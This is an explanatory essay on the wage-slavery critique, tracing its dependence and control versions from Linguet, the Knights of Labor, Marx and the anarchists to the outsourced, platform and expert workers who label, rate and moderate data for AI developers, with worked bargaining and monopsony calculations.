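# Wage slavery and AI data work: unequal bargaining power, lack of self-management, and the people who train and check AI systems

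## What wage slavery means, and who does AI data work

Wage slavery is the charge that people who must sell their labour to live are not free, even though they agree to the work. Critics of hired labour have made this charge since the eighteenth century, mostly about farm hands, factory workers and plantation workers. Critics now also make it about data work, which is the labelling, writing, ranking, checking and moderating of content that lets companies train and supervise AI systems. Some data workers are poor and have few other jobs open to them, while others are doctors and lawyers earning extra money by the hour.

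### Where the phrase comes from

The comparison between hired labour and slavery is ancient. Cicero wrote in 44 BC, with contempt for manual labourers, that their wages were a pledge of their slavery. The French journalist Simon Linguet made the comparison to complain on labourers' behalf in a 1767 treatise on civil law. Karl Marx copied long passages of the treatise into *Theories of Surplus Value* in the early 1860s, treating it as an early attack on the idea that hired labourers are free.

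Linguet wrote that the rich had taken possession of the land and everything on it, so a person without property could eat only by working to make the rich richer. Such a labourer had no particular master and could leave an employer he disliked. Linguet thought this liberty worth very little, because few people did the hiring, an immense number needed work, and a man whom nobody hired would starve. He considered need the labourer's real master, "the most terrible, the most imperious of masters". Need also determined the labourer's wage, because the hungrier he was, the less an employer had to offer him.

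Linguet also argued that an owner had a reason to keep a slave alive because he had paid for him, while a day labourer cost nothing to replace. His example was the army, which valued a pack-horse above a pioneer (a soldier who does the digging) because the horse was expensive and the man cost nothing. Friedrich Engels made the same argument about cost eighty years later.

Linguet, however, defended slavery against wage work, as Marx noted, and thought that no society could exist without some form of servitude. His objection to wage work is almost entirely about the labourer's need. The passages that Marx copied mention overseers who hurry the day labourer along, but they do not suggest that labourers might run the farm themselves.

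In the United States, the phrase "wage slavery" is associated with factories. During the 1830s, the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, recruited thousands of young women from the New England countryside and housed them in company boardinghouses. When the mills cut wages by 12.5 per cent in February 1834, about 800 women, roughly a sixth of the workforce, walked out. The strikers, who called themselves "daughters of freemen", lost within days.

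They struck again in October 1836, and the term "wage slave" may go back to that strike. In *The Lowell Mill Girls Go on Strike, 1836*, Harriet Hanson Robinson remembered the women marching through the streets to a parody of a popular song, with the lines "I cannot be a slave, I will not be a slave". She thought the song rather inappropriate. By her account, the mills had cut wages and stopped paying 25 cents a week towards each woman's board, which together cost a worker at least a dollar a week. She wrote that the strike "did no good".

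The National Park Service's *Early Strikes in Lowell* gives a different account of the 1836 strike. It describes a higher charge for board at a time of rising prices, but no wage cut, and it puts the number of strikers at 1,500 to 2,000, against Robinson's 1,200 to 1,500. Trade was booming and the mills were short of workers. The strikers knew this, and they held out for months with the help of a new association that paid for their lodging. The Boott and Merrimack companies withdrew the increase altogether, and the Hamilton company withdrew it for workers on daily pay. The Park Service is probably the better guide to how the strike ended, because it names the companies that gave way, while Robinson was eleven at the time and published her memoir sixty-two years later. On either account, the women's grievance was about money, although they sang about slavery. In the 1840s, women from the Lowell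 mills made a different kind of demand when they took up a labour paper, the *Voice of Industry*, whose contributors attacked the factory system itself as wage slavery.

The phrase "wage slavery" was common after the Civil War. The historian Lawrence Glickman wrote that it was hard to find a labour leader's speech from the 1870s to the 1890s without it. Its most serious users were the Knights of Labor. A handful of Philadelphia garment workers founded the Knights in 1869, and membership peaked at about 700,000 in 1886. The Knights admitted unskilled workers, women and black workers, but not Chinese workers.

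Alex Gourevitch (2015), in *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth*, reads the Knights of Labor as heirs to the republican political tradition, in which a free person is one who does not live under another's will. In 1882 their journal printed a definition of slavery that included people with kind masters: "he is a slave who serves the gentlest man in the world". The editors took the lines, without credit, from Algernon Sidney, an English opponent of absolute monarchy who had written them two hundred years earlier. Sidney was writing about kings and saw nothing wrong in a gentleman dismissing his servants whenever he pleased, but the Knights applied his words to employers.

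Gourevitch finds several grievances in the writing of the Knights of Labor. Workers without property have to find some employer, and that weakness lets the employer dictate the terms. Once in the workshop, they have to do as they are told. The Knights treated all this as one evil with one cure, which was for workers to own and manage their workplaces together. They founded about 500 producer cooperatives.

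The sugar strike of 1887 around Thibodaux, Louisiana, shows how closely the grievances were connected. Most of the strikers were black, and many worked for men who had once owned them. The planters paid 50 cents a day in pasteboard tickets that workers could spend only at the plantation's overpriced store, and a local Knight wrote that the tickets "make you a slave". The Knights demanded higher pay, in real money. During the strike, one of them also hoped to lease a plantation by January and run it as a cooperative. The state militia broke the strike, and over three days in November white vigilantes killed an unknown number of strikers and their relatives.

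The Knights were already in decline, partly through their own disorder and partly through repression, and by the mid-1890s the American Federation of Labor had displaced them. Under Samuel Gompers, the Federation said that labour wanted "more", and it asked for higher wages and shorter hours rather than an end to wage labour.

The sociologists Helga Hallgrimsdottir and Cecilia Benoit, writing in 2007, dated the change in union language to about 1890 and attributed it to changes in workers' circumstances. Factories had been absorbing craftsmen who used to work for themselves, wages were falling, and more people were competing for each job. Calling all wage work slavery and spending strike funds on cooperatives did little for these workers. A union that defined wage slavery as low pay could promise a remedy within the existing system. Over time, unions replaced "wage slavery" with the neutral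 "wage work".

The change from calling the wage system slavery to demanding a living wage is hard to date. Margo Anderson (1998), reviewing Glickman's book *A Living Wage*, reports that he finds the first claims to a living wage, and with them the start of this change, as early as the 1870s. If he is right, the old language and the new demand overlapped for some twenty years, and a speaker who said "wage slavery" in 1885 could have meant either bad pay or having a boss at all.

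### Two complaints and four views

That ambiguity has never gone away, and the argument is easier to follow if the two complaints have separate names.

According to the dependence view, wage slavery is wrong because people have to sell their labour. Someone who cannot afford to turn down work has less bargaining power than the buyer, and so little ability to get good terms.

According to the control view, wage slavery is wrong because workers follow orders they have no say in. Higher pay does not solve this, because a well-paid worker still spends the day carrying out someone else's decisions.

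Linguet held something close to the dependence view, and Marx later built a theory of exploitation around the sale of labour. The Knights held both views. Someone who accepts only the dependence view could be satisfied with strong unions, or with an income that let people refuse bad jobs, but someone who accepts the control view will want self-management, in which workers decide together how to do their work and what happens to the product.

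Two further positions oppose the charge. The free-exchange view is that wage work freely accepted wrongs no one and usually leaves both sides better off. The other position objects to the word "slavery" on the grounds that even a bad job is a different thing from slavery. The dispute over the word is old. Both slaveholders and the former slave Frederick Douglass compared wages with bondage, for opposite purposes.

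Poor pay and lack of control occur together in most jobs, so it is hard to tell which one a worker is objecting to. But a worker can have one problem without the other. A seamstress who sews at home has no supervisor, but she may have to accept whatever rate the merchant offers. An engineer with savings and three job offers can bargain over pay but may still spend the whole day following instructions. Some data workers are in a position similar to the seamstress's, and others are in one closer to the engineer's.

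### What data workers do

Training a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, requires human labour at particular points. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the British charity Privacy International, divides training into three stages. In the first, the model learns from a huge body of raw text, much of it gathered from the web, which nobody has to label. In the second, it learns from examples that people have written or marked as correct. In the third, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. Developers repeatedly go back to people for help, for instance to correct bad behaviour or to block the tricks that users find for getting round a model's rules.

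The oldest kind of data work is annotation. Annotators label images, recordings and text so that software can learn from them, for example by marking pedestrians and cyclists in street footage for a self-driving car. Much of the work is repetitive, but the instructions can be hard to apply. One group of annotators had to decide whether a shirt reflected in a mirror counted as an item of clothing.

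Response raters judge what a model writes. For example, a rater might see two answers to a question about getting red wine out of a wool jumper, one recommending hot water and bleach and the other cold water and a mild detergent. The rater has to notice that the first would ruin the jumper, choose the second, mark on a scale how much better it is, and perhaps write a sentence explaining why. Then another pair appears. A single choice means very little, but the developer can use a large number of them to measure which answers people prefer.

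Rubric writers prepare the criteria used to mark answers. A rubric lists the points that a good answer must contain and the errors that should lose it marks. A tax lawyer might write a difficult question about an inheritance, then list the rules that a correct answer has to apply and the exceptions it must not miss. Other people, or another model, can then use the list to mark any number of answers.

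Content moderators use a written policy to decide what is unacceptable. A moderator might open a forty-second video that a user has reported, watch a man being beaten, and decide whether the clip is news footage or a celebration of the attack. The moderator picks a category and a level of severity from the policy and moves on to the next clip. Social media companies use these decisions to take posts down, and AI developers can use the same sort of judgement to train a filter or teach a chatbot what to refuse. In a May 2024 open letter to President Biden, 97 data labellers, moderators and other AI workers in Nairobi wrote that they watched murders, child abuse and rape, often for more than eight hours a day.

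### Who employs them

Some data workers are outsourced employees of vendors, companies that sell data work to AI developers. They typically have an employment contract, a shift and a supervisor. The best-known case is Sama, whose staff in Nairobi labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, as *Time* magazine reported in January 2023.

Platform contractors have no conventional employer. They open an account on a website, pass qualifying tests that are often unpaid, and take tasks from a queue at a price per task. Privacy International collected accounts of this work. Workers in Venezuela and Colombia described timers that left no time to use the bathroom, and a task that ran over time went back into the pool for someone else. An annotator in Kenya regularly woke every few hours at night to check for tasks, because many of them appeared late and without warning. This is algorithmic management,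 in which software assigns tasks, monitors how workers perform them, and often sets the pay. These accounts come mostly from press investigations in 2023 and 2024. They show that such things happened on particular platforms, but not how common they are.

Expert contractors are professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, whom vendors pay to write and grade material in their own field. Their tasks are much like a platform contractor's, but few people can do them, so the pay is higher. Specialists earn many times as much as some Kenyan annotators, who make less than two dollars an hour.

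The categories are not clear-cut. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, reviewed 143 research papers from 2015 to 2024 on online gig workers. They distinguish crowdworkers, who do short tasks through a platform, from freelancers, who sell services on their own account and usually have more control over them. They warn that one crowdworker may have considerable autonomy and decent pay while another has neither. Across these papers, workers complained of low pay, suspension without notice and little control over how they worked. Because the review covers platform work, its findings may not apply to outsourced employees with a contract and an on-site manager.

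One or more companies usually stand between the worker and the developer. Privacy International, drawing on a 2023 investigation by *The Verge*, describes a chain from OpenAI to the vendor Scale AI, then to Scale AI's subsidiary Remotasks, and finally to annotators in Kenya. Neither Scale AI's website nor the Remotasks site mentioned the other company, and Kenyan annotators did not know that the two were connected. Some also did not know what their labels were for, since the projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst". In other cases a vendor passes work to an independent subcontractor, with the same effect.

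Long chains of contractors matter to both complaints, unequal bargaining power and lack of self-management. A worker who wants better terms cannot easily tell who can grant them. The company whose needs determine the task is often two steps removed from the worker and can truthfully say that it employs none of these people. Vendors can also move the work between countries. They have found workers in Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela, and an annotator in Kenya told reporters that tasks there were becoming scarce as the work went to Nepal and the Philippines. Remotasks later left Kenya, and workers there said it still owed them for hours they had worked.

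Nobody knows precisely how many people do data work. Two widely used estimates cover all online work, including logo design and translation, and both predate the surge in demand for expert contractors. The World Bank's 2023 report *Working Without Borders* put the number of online gig workers worldwide at between 154 million and 435 million. Otto Kässi, Vili Lehdonvirta and Fabian Stephany (2021) counted 163 million registered profiles on online labour platforms, but estimated that only about 19 million of the people registered had ever found work there, and that about 5 million had completed ten projects or earned a thousand dollars.

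Neither figure can be applied directly to AI work in 2026. Many online gig workers never work on AI projects, and both counts leave out employees of outsourcing companies. Vendors' own totals do not help much, because a vendor may count everyone who ever opened an account, and the same person may have accounts with several vendors. The available evidence is consistent with a total in the low millions or one well under a million.

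## The dependence view: people who must sell their labour get worse terms

Most people live on what they earn, and someone without savings has to find paid work within weeks. An employer can usually leave a vacancy open for longer than an applicant can go without pay. On the dependence view, this difference leaves the worker unfree and worsens the offers he gets, because the employer can hold out for better terms.

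In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that a manufacturer or merchant could generally live for a year or two on what he already had, while many workmen could not last a week without a job. In the long run, Smith thought, the employer might need the workman as much as the workman needed him, but "the necessity is not so immediate".

On the dependence view, workers can get worse terms even when employers do not lie, threaten or collude. Suppose two annotators label images equally well for the same company. One lives in a city where she could earn $10 an hour in an office. The other lives in a town where her only other work pays $2 an hour. The company has to offer the annotator in the city more than $10, but it can hire the one in the town for much less because she has so little to fall back on. She will probably take the job and be glad of it. Her situation is called quasi-voluntary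 dependence, which means agreeing to work because every available alternative is much worse. Her agreement shows that the job is better than her other work, but on the dependence view it does not show that the terms are fair.

### Marx on why workers have to sell

Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), asked why employers can always find people in this position. He began by distinguishing labour from labour power, which is a person's capacity to work. An employer buys the use of that capacity for a day or a week. For this to be possible, the worker must legally own his capacity to work, as a slave does not, and must sell it only for a limited time, because selling it once and for all would mean selling himself.

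A worker can sell his labour power because he legally owns it, but he has to sell it because he lacks the means to work for himself. A shoemaker with his own leather and tools, and enough to live on until his boots sold, could sell boots instead. People who look for factory work have none of these. Marx therefore called the wage worker "free in the double sense". He is free to sell his labour power, and he is also free, ironically, of anything else to sell. Marx insisted that the division between people with money and people with only their labour power was a product of history, not nature.

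Marx also noticed that debt could turn hired labour back into slavery. Under peonage in Mexico, which he regarded as slavery in disguise, employers gave labourers advances that they had to repay in work, and the debts passed from one generation to the next until whole families were in effect other people's property. An ordinary wage worker, by contrast, could leave any particular employer, although he then had to find another.

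Marx thought that labour power, like other goods, has a value, which is the cost of keeping the worker fit to work, raising the children who will replace him, and training him. Local habits and expectations affect what workers are considered to need, so this cost is usually above that of bare survival.

Marx then followed a cotton spinner through a day's work. The things the spinner needs for a day cost 3 shillings, which is also the value that six hours of labour produce. The mill owner pays him 3 shillings. If the spinner went home after six hours, the owner would only break even. But the owner has bought the whole day, so the spinner works for twelve hours and turns 20 pounds of cotton into yarn. The cotton costs 20 shillings, the wear on the spindle 4 and the wage 3, so the owner spends 27 shillings and sells the yarn for 30. Marx called the remaining 3 shillings surplus value.

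In Marx's example, the owner does not cheat the spinner, because he pays the full value of everything he buys, including labour power. Marx wrote that the difference between the value of that labour power and the value the spinner's work creates was good luck for the buyer "but by no means an injury to the seller". Readers still argue about whether he thought the arrangement unjust, but he certainly thought it exploitative, because the spinner works half the day unpaid. The spinner accepts this because he has nothing but his labour power to sell.

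"Unequal bargaining power" is therefore a poor summary of Marx. People who complain about bargaining power usually mean that workers get less than they would on equal terms. Marx's spinner is paid the full value of his labour power and is exploited anyway. By Marx's reasoning, exploitation would continue even if a strong union won every worker that full value, and in 1875 he compared the wage system to slavery whether the pay was better or worse. The idea that dependence is wrong because it lowers wages comes mostly from later economists.

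The claim that exactly six of the spinner's twelve hours are unpaid relies on the theory that the value of goods depends on the labour that went into them, which most economists had given up by the early twentieth century. Marx's explanation of why the spinner has to look for work at all does not rely on that theory, and it is the part of his argument that other holders of the dependence view have kept.

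### Unemployment, piece wages and middlemen

Marx assumed full payment in the spinner's case to make a point, not because he thought employers always paid in full. Elsewhere in the book, he discussed what makes wages rise and fall.

Marx started with the conditions that suit workers best. When businesses grow without changing their methods, they need more and more workers, and eventually wages rise. Workers can then buy better clothes and furniture and save a little money. He compared them to a slave who gets better food, and wrote that higher pay only loosened the "golden chain". Higher pay also tended not to last. Once wages cut into profits, businesses invested less and needed fewer workers, or they bought machinery that did the same job with fewer people.

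Workers displaced by machinery joined what Marx called the industrial reserve army, made up of the unemployed and the half-employed. Employers could draw on it when trade was good. When trade was ordinary or bad, it kept those in work from asking for much, since others were waiting to take their places. Fear of losing their jobs made people accept longer hours, which meant employers needed fewer workers, so the reserve army grew. Marx believed that general changes in wages depended entirely on the size of the reserve army.

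His example was English farming in the 1850s. War, railways, factories and mines drew labourers off the land, and the weekly wage in Wiltshire rose from seven shillings to eight. The farmers responded by buying more machinery, and there were soon too many labourers again. Economists of the time taught that high wages would correct themselves because labourers would have more children, who would compete for the same jobs, but that would have taken most of two decades.

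Marx found the opposite case in the United States. In *Value, Price and Profit*, a talk to the International Working Men's Association in 1865, he noted that American labourers kept leaving their employers to become independent farmers. Employers had to pay well to keep workers, and many Americans expected to do wage work for only part of their lives. The British government disliked the same pattern in its colonies, and for a time it set an artificially high price on colonial land to keep labourers in wage work for longer. This policy shows that officials understood that workers with an alternative could get better wages. American wages are weaker evidence, because plentiful land also made each labourer more productive, which would have raised pay anyway. The number of workers who can leave at once also matters, as the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued a century later.

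In the same talk, Marx predicted that capitalism would tend to push the average standard of wages down towards the minimum. He was wrong about the industrial countries, where real wages have risen several times over since 1865. But unemployment can weaken workers' position even while their pay rises, if their output rises faster. Marx allowed for a wide range between the lowest wage people could survive on and the highest an employer would pay. He came closest to the modern idea of bargaining power when he said that where the wage settled within that range depended on "the respective powers of the combatants".

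Marx also explained how piece wages, which pay workers for each item instead of each hour, could weaken them. The employer no longer needs to watch workers closely, because he can refuse to pay in full for a bad item. The work can then be done at home, and the employer can hand a whole batch to a middleman who finds the workers. The middleman makes his money from the difference between what the employer pays him and what he pays them. In England people called this the sweating system. Marx cited an official inquiry into child labour, which had found that when work passed through several people who each took a profit, very little reached the woman who did it.

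Piece wages had other advantages for employers. A carpet firm in Rochdale installed machines that let its weavers make 240 yards in the time 160 had taken, then proposed to cut the rate from one and a half pence a yard to one penny. The weavers would have earned the same as before, and the firm would have kept the whole gain. In Belgium, a writer on the printing trade complained in 1865 that workshops took on more people than they had work for. The workshops ran no risk, because workers on piece rates earned nothing while they waited.

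Marx admitted that piece work gave people more sense of independence, and that quick workers could earn more than the average wage. He thought it also made workers compete with one another, which lowered that average. Much of his chapter could describe a data-work platform, with its task prices, unpaid waiting and chain of contractors.

Marx was too quick, though, to call the middlemen parasites. A middleman may do useful work by finding and training workers, checking their work and paying them on time. The gap between what the buyer pays and what the worker receives has to cover those costs as well as his profit. To tell whether he is profiting from the workers' weak bargaining position, one would need to know what his services cost and whether the workers could go to another middleman or straight to the buyer.

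### Engels on the fair wage

In *A Fair Day's Wages for a Fair Day's Work*, the leading article of a new London labour paper in May 1881, Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels told English trade unionists to drop the demand in his title, which they had been making for about fifty years. He wrote that economists seemed to call a wage fair if competition produced it. He objected that competition is fair only if both sides start on equal terms. An employer who cannot agree with a worker can live on his capital for a while, but the worker has only his wages, so he has to take a job "when, where, and at what terms he can get it". Competition from the unemployed, the "reserve army" of labour, weakens him further.

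Up to this point Engels was making the same complaint as Smith. He then argued that employers pay wages out of what workers have already produced, so a fair wage would have to be the whole product. He proposed a new motto calling for working people themselves to possess the raw materials, factories and machinery.

Two weeks later, in *The Wages System*, Engels illustrated what unions could achieve by comparing bricklayers and their labourers with workers in many of the trades of London's East End. He wrote that the East End work was just as hard and no more skilled, but paid hardly half as much, and he put the difference down to the bricklayers' strong union. A single worker who tried to bargain had to give in, while a whole trade with a common fund could afford to refuse, as the Lowell strikers had done in 1836. The comparison is suggestive at best, since bricklayers differed from East End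 workers in other ways, such as not being able to do their job from a tenement room.

Engels thought that unions did no more than get workers the market value of their labour power. He wrote that the working class was degraded by getting only part of what it produced, not by "the highness or lowness of wages".

Most later supporters of the dependence view have had more modest aims. Sidney and Beatrice Webb, the English social reformers, wrote in 1897 that a lone workman could not bargain at all while the unemployed crowded round the factory gates every morning. They wanted labour law to make up for this weakness.

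### The same idea in numbers

Economists usually treat a wage bargain as the division of a gain. Suppose that an hour of someone's work is worth $20 to a company, and that the best thing she could do instead would bring her $2. Her outside option is then $2, and the deal creates a gain of $18 for the two sides to divide. The wage depends on how much of that gain she gets:

wage = outside option + share × (value of the work − outside option)

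If her share is 0.2, she earns $2 + 0.2 × $18 = $5.60. The table compares this with two ways of improving her position.

| Outside option | Worker's share | Wage | Worker's gain from the deal | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.2 | $5.60 | $3.60 | $14.40 |
| $10 | 0.2 | $12.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| $2 | 0.5 | $11.00 | $9.00 | $9.00 |

Raising her outside option to $10 more than doubles her wage, even though her work and her share of the gain stay the same. Raising her share to one half instead would increase her wage almost as much. At a share of 0.2, each extra dollar in her outside option raises her wage by 80 cents, even if she never takes that option.

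The share is harder to explain than the outside option. In 1950 John Nash showed that a few reasonable conditions, including that the two sides are in symmetrical positions, lead to an equal split when both care only about money. Later economists dropped the symmetry condition, which allows any share from 0 to 1. A union, savings that let a worker wait, or knowledge of what the buyer can afford may increase the worker's share. In practice, economists often infer the share from the wage, so it can become a label for whatever part of the wage the outside option does not explain.

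The table also shows that the two sides of this dispute are comparing different things. The worker with the poor outside option gains $3.60 an hour from the job, while the worker with the good one gains only $2, so a defender of the company can truthfully say that the job does more for the worse-off worker. A critic can point out that she also earns less than half as much for the same work.

So far the company has had nobody else to hire. Now suppose another person would do the same work for $4. The company can make $16 an hour by hiring that person instead, so hiring her adds only $20 − $16 − $2 = $2 for them to divide. At a share of 0.2 her wage falls to $2.40, and even a half share would raise it only to $3. Marx attributed this effect to the reserve army. A better outside option for her alone would not help much, because the company would hire the other person.

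### Companies that post a rate

Many workers never bargain individually, because the company announces a rate and they accept it or look elsewhere. The company's power then depends on how many workers it would lose by paying less.

Economists call this power monopsony. *A primer on monopsony power*, from the American think tank Equitable Growth, defines the word in its simplest sense as a market with a single buyer. The economist Joan Robinson introduced it in the early 1930s to explain how employers with little competition can hold down both wages and the number of jobs. Economists now use the term more widely, for any employer that can cut pay a little without losing most of its workers. An employer may have this power because finding another job takes time, or because people have reasons to stay, such as convenient hours.

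They measure this power by the labour supply elasticity, which is the percentage change in the labour a company attracts when it changes its pay by one per cent. Suppose a company employs 100 people at $10 an hour and the elasticity is 4. To attract one more worker, it has to raise pay by a quarter of one per cent, or 2.5 cents an hour. If it pays everyone the same rate, raising the pay of the other 100 costs $2.50 an hour, so the additional worker costs about $12.50 an hour in total, while the wage is about $10. The company hires only while another worker adds at least that total to its revenue, so the wage ends up at 80 per cent of what the last worker adds.

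The general formula follows in the same way. Write w for the wage, L for the number of workers and e for the elasticity. One more worker costs the company his own wage, plus the increase for everybody else:

cost of one more worker = w + L × (change in w needed to attract one more worker)

By the definition of elasticity, attracting one more worker means raising the wage by w ÷ (e × L). Multiplying this by L gives w ÷ e, so the cost is w × (1 + 1/e). A company that wants the largest profit hires until this cost equals the worker's marginal product, which is the value that one more worker adds. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives:

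wage ÷ marginal product = e ÷ (1 + e)

At an elasticity of 1, the wage is half of the marginal product. At 0.1, which is close to economists' estimates for the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, it is about 9 per cent. As the elasticity grows without limit, the wage approaches the full marginal product, as in perfect competition.

The formula describes a company that pays everyone the same rate, knows how its workers would respond and pushes pay as low as is profitable. Real companies may pay more, perhaps to comply with the law or to get better work. Kline (2025) also warns in *Labor Market Monopsony*, a review of the theory, that a wage below the marginal product is not necessarily a sign of inefficiency. People who hold the dependence view object to who gets the gain, whether or not the outcome is efficient.

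Kline describes the core of the theory as a mapping from workers' outside options to wages. A company that cuts pay slightly loses the workers who had another option almost as good, so if few workers have one, it loses few of them. Poverty makes this worse, since someone who cannot go a week without pay cannot spend a week looking for a better job.

Monopsony and poverty do not always occur together. A surgeon in a town with one hospital may earn far less than she is worth to it and still live comfortably. A cleaner in a large city with hundreds of competing employers may earn close to his full marginal product and still be poor. By the formula, the surgeon is underpaid, but the dependence view is mainly concerned with people like the cleaner.

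### Are all bargains unequal?

An obvious objection is that two people never need a deal equally, so if unequal need made a bargain wrong, hardly any bargain would be right. Someone selling a second-hand bicycle may need the money more than the buyer needs the bicycle, and nobody calls the seller a slave. Sometimes the employer needs the deal more, as when a hospital has to find an anaesthetist by this evening.

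Holders of the dependence view can accept most of this. They object to bargains in which one side faces disaster without a deal and the other faces only an inconvenience. In 1986 the legal scholar Hugh Beale gave the example of a ship's master drifting onto the rocks, who could be exploited even with the entire House of Lords on board to advise him. If a tug owner demanded most of the ship's value to rescue it, both sides would be better off than without a deal, but most people would still think the tug owner had behaved badly. Few people looking for work are in that much danger, but someone with rent due on Friday is more like the ship's master than like the seller of the bicycle. People looking for work are also in urgent need of a deal far more often than companies looking for workers.

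The Canadian law professor Michael Trebilcock raised a harder difficulty in a 1980 argument about consumer contracts. He thought the test of a seller's power was whether a customer who refused its offer could find competing sellers, not whether the offer was take-it-or-leave-it. Even if only one customer in ten compares terms, a seller that cannot treat those customers differently has to offer everyone decent terms to keep the ones who do.

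The monopsony formula rests on similar reasoning. When a company would lose four per cent of its workers for every one per cent it cut from pay, the workers who are ready to leave protect those who cannot. The company may then pay a worker with no savings close to the value of what she produces. This limits the dependence view, because a person's need does not lower her pay if enough of her colleagues have other options. The protection fails when too few colleagues have other options, or when the company can tell who is able to leave and pay the others less. A platform that knows where its workers live and sets pay by software can do this more easily than a Victorian mill owner could.

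The dependence view also lacks a clear threshold for when a wage is unfair. One can calculate that a better outside option would raise the wage from $5.60 to $12, but calling $5.60 unfair requires a moral premise, such as that a buyer should not profit from how badly off the seller is. Many defenders of wage work reject this premise and ask why a company should be blamed for poverty that it did not cause and that its jobs relieve.

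### What the view predicts for data work

Data work is a good place to test the dependence view because companies buy similar tasks from people with very different alternatives. If the view is right, pay for the same labelling task should follow what people could earn locally more closely than what the labels are worth to the developer. People who live on annotation and have few other jobs open to them should have the strongest complaint, while a lawyer who writes rubrics at weekends and could easily stop should have little to complain about, even if the work is tedious.

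It also follows that the complaint should fade only as both pay and outside options rise. In the first row of the table, a worker who loses her job falls from $5.60 to $2. If the company raised her pay to $12 and nothing else changed in her town, she would be much better off, but she would fall from $12 to $2 if she lost the job, so she might well be more anxious to please the company than before. Higher pay could end her poverty without ending her dependence, unless she could save enough to refuse work.

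Better local jobs may not help as much as the simple formula implies, because vendors can move tasks elsewhere. If wages in one country rise and the vendor leaves, workers there stop depending on it only because they have lost the work. Annotators who stay in the market would do better if alternatives improved in many of these countries at once, or if several vendors competed for the same workers.

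Expert contractors could become more dependent on AI data work. A translator who grades model answers for extra money does not depend on that work while she has her own clients. If the clients disappear, grading becomes her best offer, and the vendor can lower her hourly rate.

Marx would not have expected any of this to remove the complaint, because he thought well-paid workers were exploited too. The economists' version of the dependence view is easier to test, and the best test is the contractors who have good careers outside data work. If they still object that their work is unfree, a lack of good alternatives cannot explain their objection.

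## The control view: working under orders is the wrong, whatever the pay

The lawyer who writes rubrics at weekends and could easily stop may have a good deal to complain about on the control view, though she has little on the dependence view. Other people decide what she writes about, what counts as a good rubric and what happens to it afterwards. She had no part in choosing those people or making their rules, and doubling her rate would not give her a say.

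The writers who developed this view had much poorer people in mind, and most of them attacked low pay and subordination together. The control view consists of the objections they would still have made if wages had risen.

### Bakunin and Marx

In *The Capitalist System*, a fragment from about 1871, the Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin began, like Smith and Engels, with the complaint that the employer can wait for a deal and a hungry worker cannot. He thought this was true even when exactly as many workers applied as the employer needed.

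He then argued that hunger makes the worker only potentially a serf. The worker becomes one in fact when he makes the contract, because he "sells his person and his liberty for a given time". His labour consists of powers of body and mind that cannot be separated from him, so the employer who buys them gets the man as well. During working hours the employer is "owner of his actions and movements" and can tell him what to do and where to go.

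Bakunin also denied that production needed a boss of this kind. He agreed that somebody had to run the business, but said cooperative associations had already shown that workers could elect managers from among themselves and pay them the same wage as everyone else. In his view, capitalists kept management to themselves because it let them take ten or twenty times what a worker earned.

It is hard to tell whether Bakunin would have objected to wage work for someone with high pay and savings. He defined serfdom by obedience, which high pay does not remove, but he called the worker's whole life slavery because hunger drove workers from one employer to the next.

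Marx held that wage labour was a system of slavery "whether the worker receives better or worse payment". He made this argument in *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his response to the draft programme of two German socialist parties that were about to merge in 1875. The draft called for abolishing the wage system "together with the iron law of wages", the doctrine, associated with the socialist Ferdinand Lassalle, that wages could never stay above bare subsistence for long. Marx objected that this made low pay the reason for ending wage labour. He compared the drafters to a rebelling slave who declares that slavery must end because slaves can never be fed above a certain low maximum.

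Marx's reason in that passage is the unpaid part of the working day, as in the cotton spinner's case, and someone could accept it without objecting to orders. But Marx objected to orders too. In *Capital* he described the employer's command over a large workforce as despotic in form, and in 1864 he praised the cooperative factories for having shown that large-scale production could do without a class of masters. Bakunin and Marx were bitter political enemies, but both complained of hunger and of command. The dependence view and the control view therefore both appear in Marxist and anarchist writing alike.

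### Kropotkin and Chomsky on changing the employer

Peter Kropotkin (1920), in *The Wage System*, a reissue of a pamphlet some thirty years older, argued that public ownership would not cure the trouble with wage labour, as it might if private greed were the cause. He was criticising the collectivists, socialists who wanted the state to own the land and the factories and to pay everyone in labour notes. A worker would receive a note for eight hours and spend it in public shops, where soap might be priced at five minutes of work.

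Kropotkin worked through an example of the scheme. A hundred miners work eight hours a day for twenty days and bring up 8,000 tons of coal. Each ton has taken two hours of work, and the state issues their union 16,000 one-hour notes. If another trade disputes this rate, or a professor thinks his day is worth twice a nurse's, the state has to settle the matter. It also fixes the length of the working day. In *The Conquest of Bread*, which repeats the argument in a chapter called *The Collectivist Wages System*, Kropotkin called the new master "the great Collectivist employer—the State".

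Much of his case concerns pay. He thought nobody could say how much of the coal was due to each of the man operating the lift cage, the boy who signals to him and the miner at the coalface. He also thought that paying a doctor more than a nurse would bring back social classes. These points could persuade someone who did not care about control. His description of the scheme matters more here, because its miners own the mine in common but an authority above them still sets their hours and pay. Soviet factory workers were later in much the same position. By the end of the 1920s, the state owned the factories and a single appointed director ran each one.

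Kropotkin did not think an elected parliament would make the difference, because he saw representative government as a middle-class device for ruling workers. Chomsky (1976), the American linguist and political writer, was milder, saying in an interview about anarchism that representative democracy covers only politics and leaves the economy almost untouched. In the tradition he was describing, democratic control of one's working life is central to any real liberation, and it is missing while people are "compelled to rent themselves on the market". The passage continues in ZNetwork's *Querying Young Chomsky*, where he says these workers serve production as "ancillary tools".

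Chomsky's use of the word "compelled" reintroduces the dependence view. His description would not fit a person who rented himself out for amusement, although that person would be just as much a tool during the rental.

### The Knights of Labor inside the workshop

In Gourevitch's reading, the Knights of Labor often felt most strongly about what happened inside the workshop. An employment contract fixed the hours and the wage, and both law and custom let the employer decide almost everything else. One Knight asked whether there was any workshop where workers did not have to obey "the caprice of he who pays the wages". In 1883 a senator asked John McLelland, an officer of the Knights, how superintendents generally dealt with employees, and he answered, "orders on one side and submission on the other".

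Their examples were often small. When managers at the Riverside Mills in Rhode Island took away the garment workers' stools, the women saw this as the latest of many petty tyrannies. They threatened joint action and got the stools back. Other employers abolished the lunch break or dismissed people for reading a labour paper. A pay rise would not have answered complaints like these unless the employer also promised to stop such treatment.

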